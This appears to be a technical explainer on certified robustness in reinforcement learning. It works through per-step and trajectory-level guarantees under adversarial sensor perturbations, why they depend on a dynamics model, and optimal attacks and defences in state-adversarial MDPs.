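# Trajectory-level robustness guarantees and their dependence on a trusted dynamics model

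## What does a per-step certificate prove, and what would a trajectory guarantee add?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying them out and collecting numerical rewards. Researchers have applied it to video games, robots and self-driving cars, and most current systems use a neural network to choose each action. A very small change to a neural network's input, one that a person would ignore, can produce a completely different output.

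A per-step certificate proves that no input error up to a stated size can change the network's decision at a single step, or can change it by more than a stated amount. A trajectory guarantee proves that a whole run of decisions will collect at least a certain reward or will never reach a dangerous state. Per-step certificates are much easier to get. Deriving a trajectory guarantee from them usually requires information about the network's environment, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that information.

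### States, observations and runs

A self-driving car is travelling along a road with a wall on one side. It gets its position from a satellite receiver that can be off by up to a metre.

Such a task is usually described as a Markov decision process, $(S, A, R, p, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states, where a state is the true situation at one moment (the car's position, heading and speed). $A$ is the set of actions, such as steering angles. $R$ is the reward, a number given after each step, perhaps a point for every metre of progress and a large penalty for hitting the wall. The transition probability $p(s'|s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

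A policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns an observation into an action. The observation may differ from the state, so *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two. The state is where the car is, and the observation is what the receiver reports. A trajectory is the full sequence of states, observations and actions in one run, and a rollout is a trajectory produced by running the policy, on the road or in a model. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along the trajectory, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$.

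The policy and the environment form a closed loop in which the observation determines the action, the action helps determine the next state, and the next state produces the next observation. A dynamics model describes the environment's half of the loop, specifying which next states can follow from a given state and action. For the car, this could be an equation (new position equals old position plus speed times elapsed time, with some allowance for wind) or a neural network fitted to driving logs.

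The receiver's error is an observation perturbation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalized it in a way that much later work uses. An imaginary adversary $\nu$ replaces the true state $s$ with a false reading $\nu(s)$, and the policy acts on that reading. The adversary cannot move the car, so the next state still follows from where the car really is. A gust of wind or a worn brake, by contrast, would change the environment itself. Even if nobody is attacking the car, the adversary represents the worst possible measurement error.

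An adversary with no limits would make the question pointless, so it must choose from an allowed set $B(s)$ of readings near $s$. In their experiments Zhang and colleagues use

$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : \|s-\hat{s}\|_\infty \le \epsilon\},$$

which lets every component of the reading shift by up to $\epsilon$ independently. That suits the pixels of an image, which all share one scale. It suits a car less well, since a metre of position and a degree of heading are hardly the same size of mistake. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each component its own limit, and allow a limit of zero for anything the car knows exactly.

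### How a per-step certificate works

There are infinitely many readings in $B(s)$, so nobody can test them one by one. Bound propagation covers them all at once. A typical network alternates weighted sums with a function called a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Given the lowest and highest value of each input, arithmetic yields the lowest and highest value of each weighted sum, then of each ReLU, and so on to the output. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, work through a toy network whose two inputs range over $[-2,2]$ and $[-1,3]$. Its first layer computes $2x_1+x_2$ and $-3x_1+4x_2$, which lie in $[-5,7]$ and $[-10,18]$. The ReLUs narrow these to $[0,7]$ and $[0,18]$, and the remaining layers lead to an output somewhere in $[-56,32]$.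 The exact range is about $-33$ to $18.9$. The computed interval is an over-approximation, guaranteed to contain every output that can occur but also containing some that cannot. It is too wide because the method treats each neuron as if it could reach its extreme regardless of the others. An output of $-56$ would need one neuron to be at its maximum of 28 while its neighbour is at zero, and no single input does both.

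Tighter methods carry straight lines through the network instead of plain numbers. Where a ReLU's input range lies wholly on one side of zero, the ReLU already is a straight line over that range; where the range straddles zero, the method traps the bend between two lines. The outcome is a pair of linear functions that enclose the policy over a whole set $X$ of inputs, which Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write as

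$$\forall x \in X:\quad \underline{W}x+\underline{b} \;\le\; \pi(x) \;\le\; \overline{W}x+\overline{b}.$$

Zhang and colleagues report that such linear bounds take only a few times as much computation as running the network. Finding the exact range is NP-hard, so the work required can grow very quickly with the size of the network. If the linear bounds are too loose to certify the step and no counterexample has been found, the result is inconclusive. A verifier can then split $B(s)$ into smaller regions, or split a ReLU that could be active or inactive into those two cases, and bound each part again until every part passes or one yields a real counterexample.

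What comes out depends on the kind of action. Suppose the car can only steer left, steer right or go straight, and its network gives each option a score (a Q-value, the return it predicts after that action) and takes the highest. Let $a^*$ be the choice at the true state. The certificate then needs an upper bound on $Q(\hat{s},a)-Q(\hat{s},a^*)$ that is zero or less for every other action $a$, over every reading $\hat{s}$ in $B(s)$. If that holds, no allowed reading can lift a rival action above $a^*$, and the action stays the same. With a continuous steering angle, an unchanged action is too much to ask for, so the certificate is a number $U_s$ with

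$$\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \|\pi(\hat{s})-\pi(s)\| \;\le\; U_s,$$

for instance a proof that the steering moves by no more than two degrees. One can also turn the question round. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, define the per-state certificate as the largest perturbation that leaves the action as it was, and they calculate a safe lower estimate of it by averaging the network's scores over random noise.

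A car on the road has a sensor reading but not the true state. Everett and colleagues therefore draw the set around the reading, so that it covers every true state that could have produced it, and have the system take the action with the highest guaranteed minimum score. This helps when a decision turns out to be fragile, because the car still has to act.

All these calculations use only the network's weights, one observation or state, and the size of $B(s)$, not the brakes, the width of the road or the wall. If the same network controlled a truck that weighed five times as much, every per-step certificate would remain valid. Akinwande and colleagues call this open-loop verification because it examines the network in isolation from the system it controls. Scores such as Q-values carry some information about the future from training, but they are the network's estimates, and a certificate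 that bounds an estimate does not bound the return the car will actually collect.

### Two forms of trajectory guarantee

One form of trajectory guarantee is a lower bound on the return. For a policy $\pi$, a set of starting states $S_0$ and a run of $T$ steps, it reads

$$\forall s_0\in S_0,\ \forall \nu \text{ with } \nu(s)\in B(s):\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t\Big] \ge J_{\min},$$

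where each action follows $\pi(\cdot|\nu(s_t))$ and each next state follows $p(\cdot|s_t,a_t)$. In words: from any of these starting states, and whatever the allowed adversary does, the average return is at least $J_{\min}$. The lowest average return that an allowed adversary can actually force is the worst-case return, and a certificate supplies a number that is provably no higher. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, state the same idea as a limit on the damage. Writing $R(\pi)$ for the expected return without an adversary and $R(\pi\circ\nu)$ for the expected return with one, they require $R(\pi)-R(\pi\circ\nu)<\Delta$ for every allowed $\nu$.

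In their worked example, the state is a single number that starts at 1. The policy takes the reading as its action, the reward is state plus action, and the next state is also state plus action, with some random noise of average zero. The adversary can shift each reading by up to 0.5. Without interference, two steps earn 6 on average. With it, the first action can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, so the first reward lies between 1.5 and 2.5, as does the second state, ignoring noise. The adversary then shifts the second reading, so the second action can be anything from 1 to 3, and the total reward lies between 4 and 8. The certified lower bound is therefore 4, and an adversary that subtracts 0.5 both times reduces the average total to 4. The range for the second state comes from the transition rule and can't be computed without it.

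Statements of this type can look alike and differ a good deal in strength, depending on what "all" ranges over.

Zhang and colleagues trained a network for the video game Pong whose every action during the test runs had a certificate, but they note that this covers only the starting conditions of those runs. The game starts randomly, and nobody can test every possible start. Yang and colleagues average over starting states drawn from a distribution, which gives a weaker guarantee than one that holds for each starting state.

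The adversary's budget matters just as much, because two certificates with the same $\epsilon$ can cover very different threats. Wu and colleagues let the adversary use the full $\epsilon$ at every step. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) gives it one budget for the entire run, $(\sum_t\|\delta_t\|_p^p)^{1/p}\le\epsilon$, where $\delta_t$ is the shift at step $t$. With $p=2$, an adversary that uses the full $\epsilon$ at each of a hundred steps reaches a total of $10\epsilon$ by this measure.

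An expected return can also hide rare disasters, because it averages over the environment's randomness. If a crash lowers the return by 100 points and happens once in a thousand runs, it lowers the expected return by only 0.1 points. Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish bounds on the expected return, bounds on a percentile of the return and an absolute lower bound. Li and colleagues replace the plain average with $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(\beta\cdot\text{return})]$ for a negative $\beta$. When $\beta$ is close to zero, this is roughly the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance, so their guarantee is lower for policies with more variable returns as well as for those with lower average returns.

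Someone who mostly cares about the wall may prefer the other form of guarantee, a proof that the car never enters an unsafe state. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, write it for a starting state $x_0$ as

$$\forall t\in[t_0,T],\ \forall e(\cdot),\ \forall d(\cdot):\quad \xi_{x_0}(t)\notin F.$$

Here $\xi_{x_0}(t)$ is the state at time $t$, $e(\cdot)$ is any allowed history of perception errors, $d(\cdot)$ is any allowed history of physical disturbances such as wind, and $F$ is the set of failure states. The formula contains no average. In one of the paper's cases, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and uses a camera and a neural network to estimate its distance from the centreline. It fails if it gets 10 metres or more to either side, and the analysis covers 20 seconds.

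Akinwande and colleagues express the same requirement with sets. Applying the closed loop once to the set $I$ of all permitted initial states, with every allowed disturbance, gives the set $X_1$ of all states the system can be in after one step. Applying it again gives $X_2$, and so on. The system is safe if none of these reachable sets $X_t$ overlaps the unsafe set for step $t$, which may differ from step to step to allow for a moving obstacle. Akinwande and colleagues also require the system to get to a goal region at some step within the horizon from every initial state, because otherwise a car that never moves could meet the requirements.

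Both forms must specify three things that a per-step certificate does not. The first is the set of states from which the run may begin, whereas a per-step certificate concerns a given state. The second is the horizon. A proof that covers twenty seconds of taxiing does not cover the twenty-first, although this limit matters less for discounted returns, because with $\gamma$ below 1 the return over a long enough finite run is arbitrarily close to the infinite sum. The third is the rule for the next state, which enters the return bound as $p$ and the safety proof through the equations of motion that produce $\xi$. A cautious choice of starting set or horizon only narrows the guarantee, but the rule for next states is a claim about the environment and can be false.

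## Why can the policy alone not settle what happens over a whole trajectory?

A guarantee over a whole trajectory still depends on the rule for next states, even when a per-step certificate, however tight, has been proved at every state. An example with one policy in two environments, simple enough to work out by hand, shows this.

### One policy, two environments

Let the state $s$ be a single number, say the car's offset from the middle of its lane. The run is safe as long as $|s|\le 1$, and the car starts at 0. The policy steers against the offset, $\pi(s)=-0.5s$, and the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction. For any true state $s$ and any reading $\hat{s}$ within 0.1 of it,

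$$|\pi(\hat{s})-\pi(s)| = 0.5\,|\hat{s}-s| \le 0.05.$$

This per-step certificate is the best possible for this policy. It holds at every state, and its bound is exact, since an error of 0.1 moves the action by 0.05.

The environment follows $s' = g\,s + a$, where $g$ sets how fast an existing offset grows if nobody steers. Suppose $g$ is 1.4 in one environment and 1.7 in the other. With a reading error $e_t$ at step $t$, the closed loop is

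$$s_{t+1} = g\,s_t - 0.5\,(s_t+e_t) = (g-0.5)\,s_t - 0.5\,e_t.$$

Each step therefore multiplies the offset by $k=g-0.5$ and adds at most 0.05 to it. Because $k$ is positive in both environments, the adversary does most harm by pushing the same way every time, which it achieves by making the sensor read 0.1 too low at every step. After $t$ steps the offset is

$$0.05\,(1+k+k^2+\dots+k^{t-1}).$$

For $g=1.4$, $k$ is 0.9 and the sum stays below $0.05/(1-0.9)=0.5$. For $g=1.7$, $k$ is 1.2 and the sum equals $0.25\,(1.2^t-1)$, which first exceeds 1 at step 9, when $1.2^t$ exceeds 5.

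| Step | Largest offset, $g=1.4$ | Largest offset, $g=1.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.205 | 0.372 |
| 8 | 0.285 | 0.825 |
| 9 | 0.306 | 1.040 |
| 20 | 0.439 | 9.334 |

A program that takes a policy and its per-step certificates and outputs either "safe" or "not proven" receives the same inputs for both environments, so it must give the same output. "Safe" would be false for $g=1.7$, so a program that never outputs a false "safe" must output "not proven" for both, even for the car that can't get halfway to the limit. No program can avoid this with the same inputs, and the certificates can't be tightened because they are already exact.

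An attack can push the car past the limit even when the loop is stable. With $g=1.7$, any small nudge grows even without an attack. With $g=1.46$, the factor $k$ is 0.96 and every nudge dies away, yet the offset under constant attack heads towards 1.25 and passes the limit of 1 at step 40. The dividing line is $g=1.45$, so a small error in measuring $g$ can change whether the car is judged safe. The policy's certificate isn't enough for shorter runs either. Over eight steps the car with $g=1.7$ is safe, but for any horizon of two steps or more, some larger $g$ breaks the limit (for two steps, any $g$ above 19.5).

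Control theorists call the property that keeps the car safe at $g=1.4$ exponential incremental stability, which means that differences between two runs fade at a fixed rate. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) defines it so that a difference of $\|u_k-u'_k\|$ between the actions at step $k$ contributes at most $C\rho^{t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|$ to the gap at the end of step $t$, for some $C\ge1$ and $\rho<1$. With $C=1$, $\rho=0.9$ and an action difference of 0.05 at every step, these contributions add up to the same 0.5 limit as before. The stability depends on the dynamics as well as the policy, so the policy alone doesn't determine it.

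Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result. They construct two environments that are each stable on their own, and a linear policy for each that keeps it stable but makes the other environment unstable. So even knowing that an environment is stable on its own doesn't settle whether a given policy will keep it stable.

They use this to study a robot that learns by copying an expert's recorded actions without knowing the dynamics. For a broad class of smooth policies, they find problems where the error during execution grows at least as fast as $1.05^H$ times the copying error, where $H$ is the number of steps, until it reaches a cap. Over 100 steps that factor is about 130. They average the copying error over the expert's data, whereas a certificate bounds the worst case, but in both settings a small error at each step does not ensure a small error over the whole run. If the learner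 knew the dynamics, it could avoid this growth by restricting itself to policies that keep the environment stable. Some policies outside the class, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, also avoid this growth on these problems.

*VeRecycle* (2025) deals with certificates which guarantee, with at least a stated probability, that a system will reach a target while avoiding unsafe states. If the dynamics change, even in a known part of the state space, the certificate needs validating again, even though the policy hasn't changed. The method reuses what it can of the old certificate, and in the worked example it gets a new guaranteed probability of 0.70 without retraining any network.

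### A bound that holds in every environment

It would be too strong to conclude that the policy alone can prove nothing about a trajectory. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound, their Theorem 5, in which the dynamics do not appear. Write $V_\pi(s)$ for the expected return from state $s$ without an adversary and $\tilde{V}_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)$ for the worst-case return from the same state. Then

$$\max_{s}\big\{V_\pi(s)-\tilde{V}_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)\big\} \le \alpha\,\max_{s}\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big),$$

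$$\alpha = 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|.$$

$D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between two probability distributions, half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. If a policy steers left with probability 0.50 given the true state and 0.51 given a false reading, and otherwise steers right, the distance between its two action distributions is 0.01.

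The proof treats the attacked policy as another policy in the same environment. It then applies a theorem from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) that bounds how far the returns of two policies can differ when their action distributions are close. The bound holds for any dynamics because it allows for the worst case, in which one different action can spoil every later reward.

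The drawback is that $\alpha$ is large. With $\gamma=0.99$, a common choice, $\alpha$ is $19{,}802\cdot\max|R|$. Discounted rewards can add up to at most $100\cdot\max|R|$ in either direction, so the return can't fall by more than $200\cdot\max|R|$. Theorem 5 improves on that trivial limit only if the largest change in the action distribution is below about 0.01. If rewards are never negative, the return can fall by at most $100\cdot\max|R|$ and the threshold is about 0.005. Roughly, $\alpha$ is this large because discounting at 0.99 leaves about 100 steps that count. The action can go wrong at any of them, and each mistake can lower the reward by up to $2\max|R|$ on each of about 100 later steps, which makes about $20{,}000\cdot\max|R|$.

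With a threshold this low, a factor of two in the definition of distance matters. The proof of Theorem 5 uses the halved sum, as Achiam and colleagues do. A later lemma in the same appendix, for policies that add Gaussian noise to their actions, omits the factor of one half, so its distance runs from 0 to 2. Using the lemma's value in Theorem 5 still gives a valid bound, but one twice as loose as necessary.

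The constant $\alpha$ is also slightly too small, because Zhang and colleagues omit a division by $1-\gamma$ from the first of two terms in the theorem by Achiam and colleagues. Restoring it makes $\alpha$ equal to $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 20,000 instead of 19,802. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), a paper on training policies inside learned models, derives the same total for the effect of a policy change, while *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) repeats the smaller constant in a version of the bound that uses a different distance. The correction does not change the 0.01 threshold.

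An artificial environment shows that the smaller constant is actually wrong, if only slightly. Suppose every step pays $+R$ until the first wrong action, and every step from then on pays $-R$. The policy always acts correctly on a true reading and errs with probability $\delta$ on a false one. The expected loss is exactly

$$\frac{2R\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)},$$

which exceeds $19{,}802\,R\,\delta$ when $\delta$ is below about 0.0001.

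An argument in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) gives a sharper bound than Theorem 5. If two policies' action distributions are never more than $\delta$ apart, we can run them side by side on shared random numbers so that they pick the same action with probability at least $1-\delta$ at each step. The chance that they have chosen different actions within $t$ steps is then at most $1-(1-\delta)^t$, and until they do, they are in the same states. Adding up the possible loss over all steps gives the formula above. The artificial environment attains this bound exactly, so no bound built only from $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\max|R|$ can be tighter.

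Even the best possible bound is weak. It allows a loss of about $18\cdot\max|R|$ at $\delta=0.001$, $100\cdot\max|R|$ at $\delta=0.01$ (half the largest possible loss), and $183\cdot\max|R|$ at $\delta=0.1$. The same policy might lose nothing in an environment where its actions hardly matter.

The bound is useless for the lane example because the policy is deterministic. A shift of 0.05 in the action replaces one certain outcome with another, so the total variation distance is 1 however small the shift. Simchowitz and colleagues describe a related problem in learning. One can learn a smooth function from $n$ samples to within an error of about $1/n$, but in the worst case the learned function will almost never match the true one exactly.

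Adding random noise to the steering makes the two distributions overlap, but reducing the distance between them to 0.01 for a shift of 0.05 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 2. Noise that large would, more often than not, carry the car from the centre of the lane past the safety limit of 1 in a single step.

Similar bounds exist for safety costs, which count violations of a constraint. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) bounds the cost under attack using how quickly the policy's action distribution changes with its input and how large the perturbation may be. The added cost vanishes if the perturbation shrinks to zero or the policy takes the same action everywhere. The side-by-side argument also shows that an attack can raise the probability of a violation within $T$ steps by at most $1-(1-\delta)^T$. Over 100 steps,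 that is about 63 percentage points for $\delta=0.01$ and under 10 for $\delta=0.001$.

### What a useful guarantee needs

The policy alone can give a useful trajectory guarantee only when the adversary can almost never change the action. Otherwise, the guarantee requires either a dynamics model or samples from the environment.

A partial model can be enough if it contains the right fact. In the lane example, it would be enough to know that $g$ lies between $-0.45$ and $1.45$. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) bounds how far an observation adversary can shift the distribution of visited states, using a constant $L_P$ for how strongly the next state's distribution responds to the action. If one adds the same random noise to both lane environments (without noise, no finite $L_P$ exists), they have the same $L_P$, because $g$ multiplies the state and not the action, so the bound is the same for both.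 With the full transition probabilities, one can compute the worst-case return exactly, using a recursive equation that Zhang and colleagues derive for the adversary.

Samples of the right kind supply information about the dynamics without an explicit model of them. If the car starts at exactly 0 and its readings are perfect, it stays at 0 in both environments, so even a million such rollouts would not distinguish the two. Rollouts with errors in the readings would soon show the difference. Li and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the observations and certify the policy that acts on the noisy readings.

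*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a survey of methods for proving that controllers stay safe, distinguishes sampling-based guarantees, which hold with some probability, from worst-case certificates, which require known dynamics or extra regularity conditions on the certificate.

The remaining option is to prove that the attack never changes the action. If that holds at every step of a run, the attacked run is identical to the unattacked one, so the comparison doesn't depend on the dynamics. The Pong certificate described earlier works this way. But it only shows that the attack doesn't lower the score. The score of the unattacked run has to be found separately, and in Pong it was found by playing the game.

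The option also quickly becomes impractical once a few steps lack a certificate. Zhang and colleagues point out that one would then have to try every action the adversary could cause. With $m$ possible actions at each of $n$ uncertified steps, this requires $m^n$ runs (they print $n^m$). Thirty such steps with two possible actions each require more than a billion runs, each in the environment or a model of it.

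## How much can an attack on observations lower the return?

Many of those billion runs pass through the same states, so someone who knows the transition probabilities can compute the worst return from each state once and reuse it. Zhang and colleagues derive a recursive equation that does this for any fixed policy, as long as the environment has few enough states to list.

### The best attack on a fixed policy

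A state-adversarial Markov decision process, $(S, A, B, R, p, \gamma)$, is an ordinary Markov decision process plus a set $B(s)$ of readings the adversary may choose from in each state $s$. The adversary knows the true state when it picks a reading, and its reward is the negative of the policy's.

Two older models of uncertainty don't fit attacks on observations. In a robust Markov decision process, the policy sees the true state and the adversary changes the transition probabilities, which describes a worn brake better than a faulty sensor. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the readings are noisy, but the noise follows fixed probabilities and doesn't adapt to the policy to lower its return.

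For a fixed policy, let $V(s)$ be a guess at the worst-case return from each state. The adversary's Bellman operator $\mathscr{L}$ turns the guess into a better one:

$$(\mathscr{L}V)(s) = \min_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \sum_{a} \pi(a|\hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

The bracket is the reward for one transition plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The sum over $s'$ averages this over the possible next states, and the sum over $a$ averages it over the actions the policy might take after seeing $\hat{s}$. The adversary picks the reading $\hat{s}$ that makes the total smallest. A false reading affects only the policy's choice of action. The transition probability $p(s'|s,a)$ still depends on the true state, and evaluating the formula requires knowing this probability.

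Applying $\mathscr{L}$ repeatedly converges to the true worst-case return from any starting guess. Suppose two guesses differ by at most $D$ at every state. After one application they differ by at most $\gamma D$, because the next states' values enter only as averages multiplied by $\gamma$, and taking the smallest of several totals can't widen the gap. With $\gamma=0.99$, this bound halves after 69 applications. All guesses therefore converge to the same function, which must be the true worst-case return because that return satisfies $V=\mathscr{L}V$.

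An adversary attacking a fixed, memoryless policy faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which its actions are the readings it gives the policy and its rewards are the policy's rewards with the sign reversed. With finitely many states and actions, such a process has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless, so some optimal attack is too.

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to attackers who can also change the true state, the action or the reward. They prove that the best attack can be computed in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In their test, a policy crosses a 10-by-10 grid with lava in some cells, and the attacker can interfere only in two corner regions. The policy earns 3 without an attack, but the best attack on its observations leads it into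 lava repeatedly and lowers its return to −100.

### A worked example with three states

Suppose a car can be in the middle of its lane, at the edge of the lane or in a ditch. When the reading is "middle", the policy holds course, which earns a reward of 1. When the reading is "edge", it steers, which slows the car and earns 0.5. Steering takes the car from the edge to the middle, or from the middle to the edge. Holding course in the middle keeps it there. Holding course at the edge puts it in the ditch with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves it at the edge. A car in the ditch earns nothing more. The adversary can report "middle" as "edge" or "edge" as "middle", and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

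The operator gives two equations, in which the first entry in each bracket is the value of an honest reading:

$$V(\text{middle}) = \min\{\,1+0.9\,V(\text{middle}),\;\; 0.5+0.9\,V(\text{edge})\,\},$$

$$V(\text{edge}) = \min\{\,0.5+0.9\,V(\text{middle}),\;\; 1+0.9\,(1-q)\,V(\text{edge})\,\}.$$

If the initial guess is zero everywhere, the first three applications give 0.5, 0.95 and 1.355 for both states, whether $q$ is 0.1 or 0.5, and the adversary does best to lie in the middle and tell the truth at the edge. At the fourth application, an honest reading at the edge is worth $0.5+0.9\times1.355$, about 1.72, while a false one is worth about 2.10 if $q=0.1$ and 1.61 if $q=0.5$. The adversary therefore does better to lie there too only when $q=0.5$. Later applications don't change the adversary's choices for either $q$, and the worst-case return from the middle settles at 5 for $q=0.1$ and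 at 2.14 for $q=0.5$.

| Attack | Return from the middle, $q=0.1$ | Return from the middle, $q=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Honest readings | 10 | 10 |
| Always report "edge" | 5 | 5 |
| Always report the opposite | 5.24 | 2.14 |

If the reading is always "edge", the car weaves across its lane and earns half the reward. If the reading is always wrong, the car holds its course at the edge until it falls into the ditch, which lowers the return more only when $q$ exceeds 1/9. A tester who believed that $q$ was 0.1 would therefore always report "edge". If $q$ were really 0.5, the tester would measure a return of 5, more than twice the worst-case return.

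Many early attacks ignored the dynamics and tried to push the policy away from its preferred action at every step. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, construct a grid in which the routes to the prize and the penalty both pass through one cell and leave it to the right, so an attacker who disturbs the action in that cell steers the policy away from the penalty. Their attack first trains a separate policy to find the lowest-scoring behaviour, then perturbs the observations so that the victim imitates that policy.

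### Why the best defence is harder to find

The defender has to choose a policy knowing that the adversary will respond to it. Zhang and colleagues show what can go wrong with three states arranged in a circle, where each action either stays put or moves one place round. Moving out of $S_1$ earns 1, as does staying in $S_2$ or in $S_3$, and everything else earns nothing. The adversary may report any state as any other, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. (The transition list they print doesn't fit their own values, but this version does.)

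| Policy | Worst case from $S_1$ | From $S_2$ | From $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in $S_1$, stay in $S_2$ and $S_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Flip a coin at every step | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The policy in the first row earns the best possible return, 100, from every state when its readings are true. Under attack it earns nothing, because the adversary can always trigger the wrong action. Every other deterministic policy that reacts to its readings also earns nothing under attack. The coin-flipping policy ignores its readings, so the attack doesn't affect it, and no deterministic policy does at least as well under attack from all three states. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any other policy from every state.

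The table also shows that no policy is best from every starting state. To earn 100 from $S_2$ and $S_3$, a policy must stay whatever the reading, but then it earns nothing from $S_1$, where the coin-flipping policy earns 50. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove that an optimal stationary policy, one that applies the same rule at every step and is best from every state, does not always exist. They leave open whether a policy that remembers past readings could do better.

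*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) proves with the same example that the idea also fails for policies with memory. The adversary can send the same reading at every step, so a policy that sees only readings and its own actions can't distinguish between runs that start in $S_1$ and runs that start in $S_2$. To earn 100 from $S_2$ under that attack, a policy must stay at every step, so it also stays at every step from $S_1$ and earns nothing.

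A best defence exists once the probabilities of the starting states are fixed. It is one half of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. This defence is hard to find because the adversary knows the true state and the defender doesn't. McMahan and colleagues note that even against a single known attack, the defender has to solve a partially observable decision process. They conclude that finding a nearly optimal defence is NP-hard, even if both sides use only strategies without memory. If the attacker can alter states, actions and rewards but not observations, the defender always knows the true state and can find a best defence in polynomial time by working backwards from the last step.

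A problem that is hard in general can still have easy instances. In the lava grid, McMahan and colleagues compute a defence that follows a path between the two corner regions where the attacker can interfere, and it still earns 3 under the strongest attack. The defence gives up no return only because the grid contains a safe path of the right length.

Memory can help both the attacker and the defender, and which side gains more depends on the game. In a two-step game that Kaplowitz and colleagues solve by hand, memory helps the attacker more: the defender can expect 0.25 if neither side has memory and 0 if both do. In the Atari game Freeway, they find that memory helps the defender more. They started each run at random in one of two positions whose screens the adversary could make indistinguishable, because in the unmodified game one fixed sequence of moves was optimal, and a player that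 ignores the screen can't be fooled. The expected score over 12 decisions was 0.857 without an adversary, 0.759 with an adversary and no memory on either side, and 0.817 with an adversary and memory on both sides.

The algorithm splits each step into two half-steps, so that only the adversary decides in one and only the policy decides in the other. An existing solver for games where one player sees more than the other can then solve the resulting game. Solving time rises steeply with the length of the run. On random games with four actions, it was 1.5 seconds at depth 6, 52 seconds at depth 8 and 2,200 seconds at depth 10, where the game had 3.1 million states.

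### Attacks give upper bounds, calculations give lower bounds

The average return measured under an attack is an upper bound on the worst-case return, apart from sampling error. A stronger attack might lower the return further, so a guarantee needs a lower bound on the worst-case return.

In the lane example the calculation began at 0, and no return there can be lower than 0. The operator preserves order, so a guess below the true worst case stays below it after each application. The values 0.5, 0.95 and 1.355 were therefore valid lower bounds, for either value of $q$, before the calculation had finished. Starting from 10, the highest possible return, would have produced upper bounds that fall towards the same limit. The solver in Kaplowitz and colleagues' work also computes both lower and upper bounds, and for Freeway it stopped with the value between 0.816584 and 0.816861. The lower figure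 holds against every allowed adversary, with or without memory, for those two starting positions and those 12 decisions. To get it, they had to enumerate every situation reachable within 12 decisions, using the game program itself as the dynamics model.

Simulated robots have continuous states that can't be listed, so researchers have mostly measured how much particular attacks lower the return. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2020 using MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which policies learn to make jointed bodies run. They averaged each result over 50 runs. On Hopper, a one-legged body, the strongest of five attacks cut a standard policy's return from 3,168 to 734. A policy trained with a penalty on how much its actions change when observations are perturbed fell from 3,704 to 1,224.

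A year later, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked the same kinds of policy with a trained adversary in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. They treated the policy and the simulator as one black box and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a second network, which chose the perturbations and received the negative of the policy's reward. This takes many runs but no equations or access to the policy's weights. On Ant, a four-legged body, a standard policy earned 5,687 without an attack and 268 under the strongest earlier attack. The trained adversary reduced this to −872 by making the body run backwards. A policy trained with the penalty looked fairly safe under the earlier attacks, earning 3,412, but the trained adversary reduced this to 2,511. The paper puts "optimal" in quotation marks when describing its attack because a trained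 network only approximates the best adversary.

They then trained policies with a memory of past readings against such adversaries, updating the policy and the adversary in turn. With the penalty added, this produced an Ant policy that earned 5,359 without an attack and 3,765 under the strongest of six kinds of attack.

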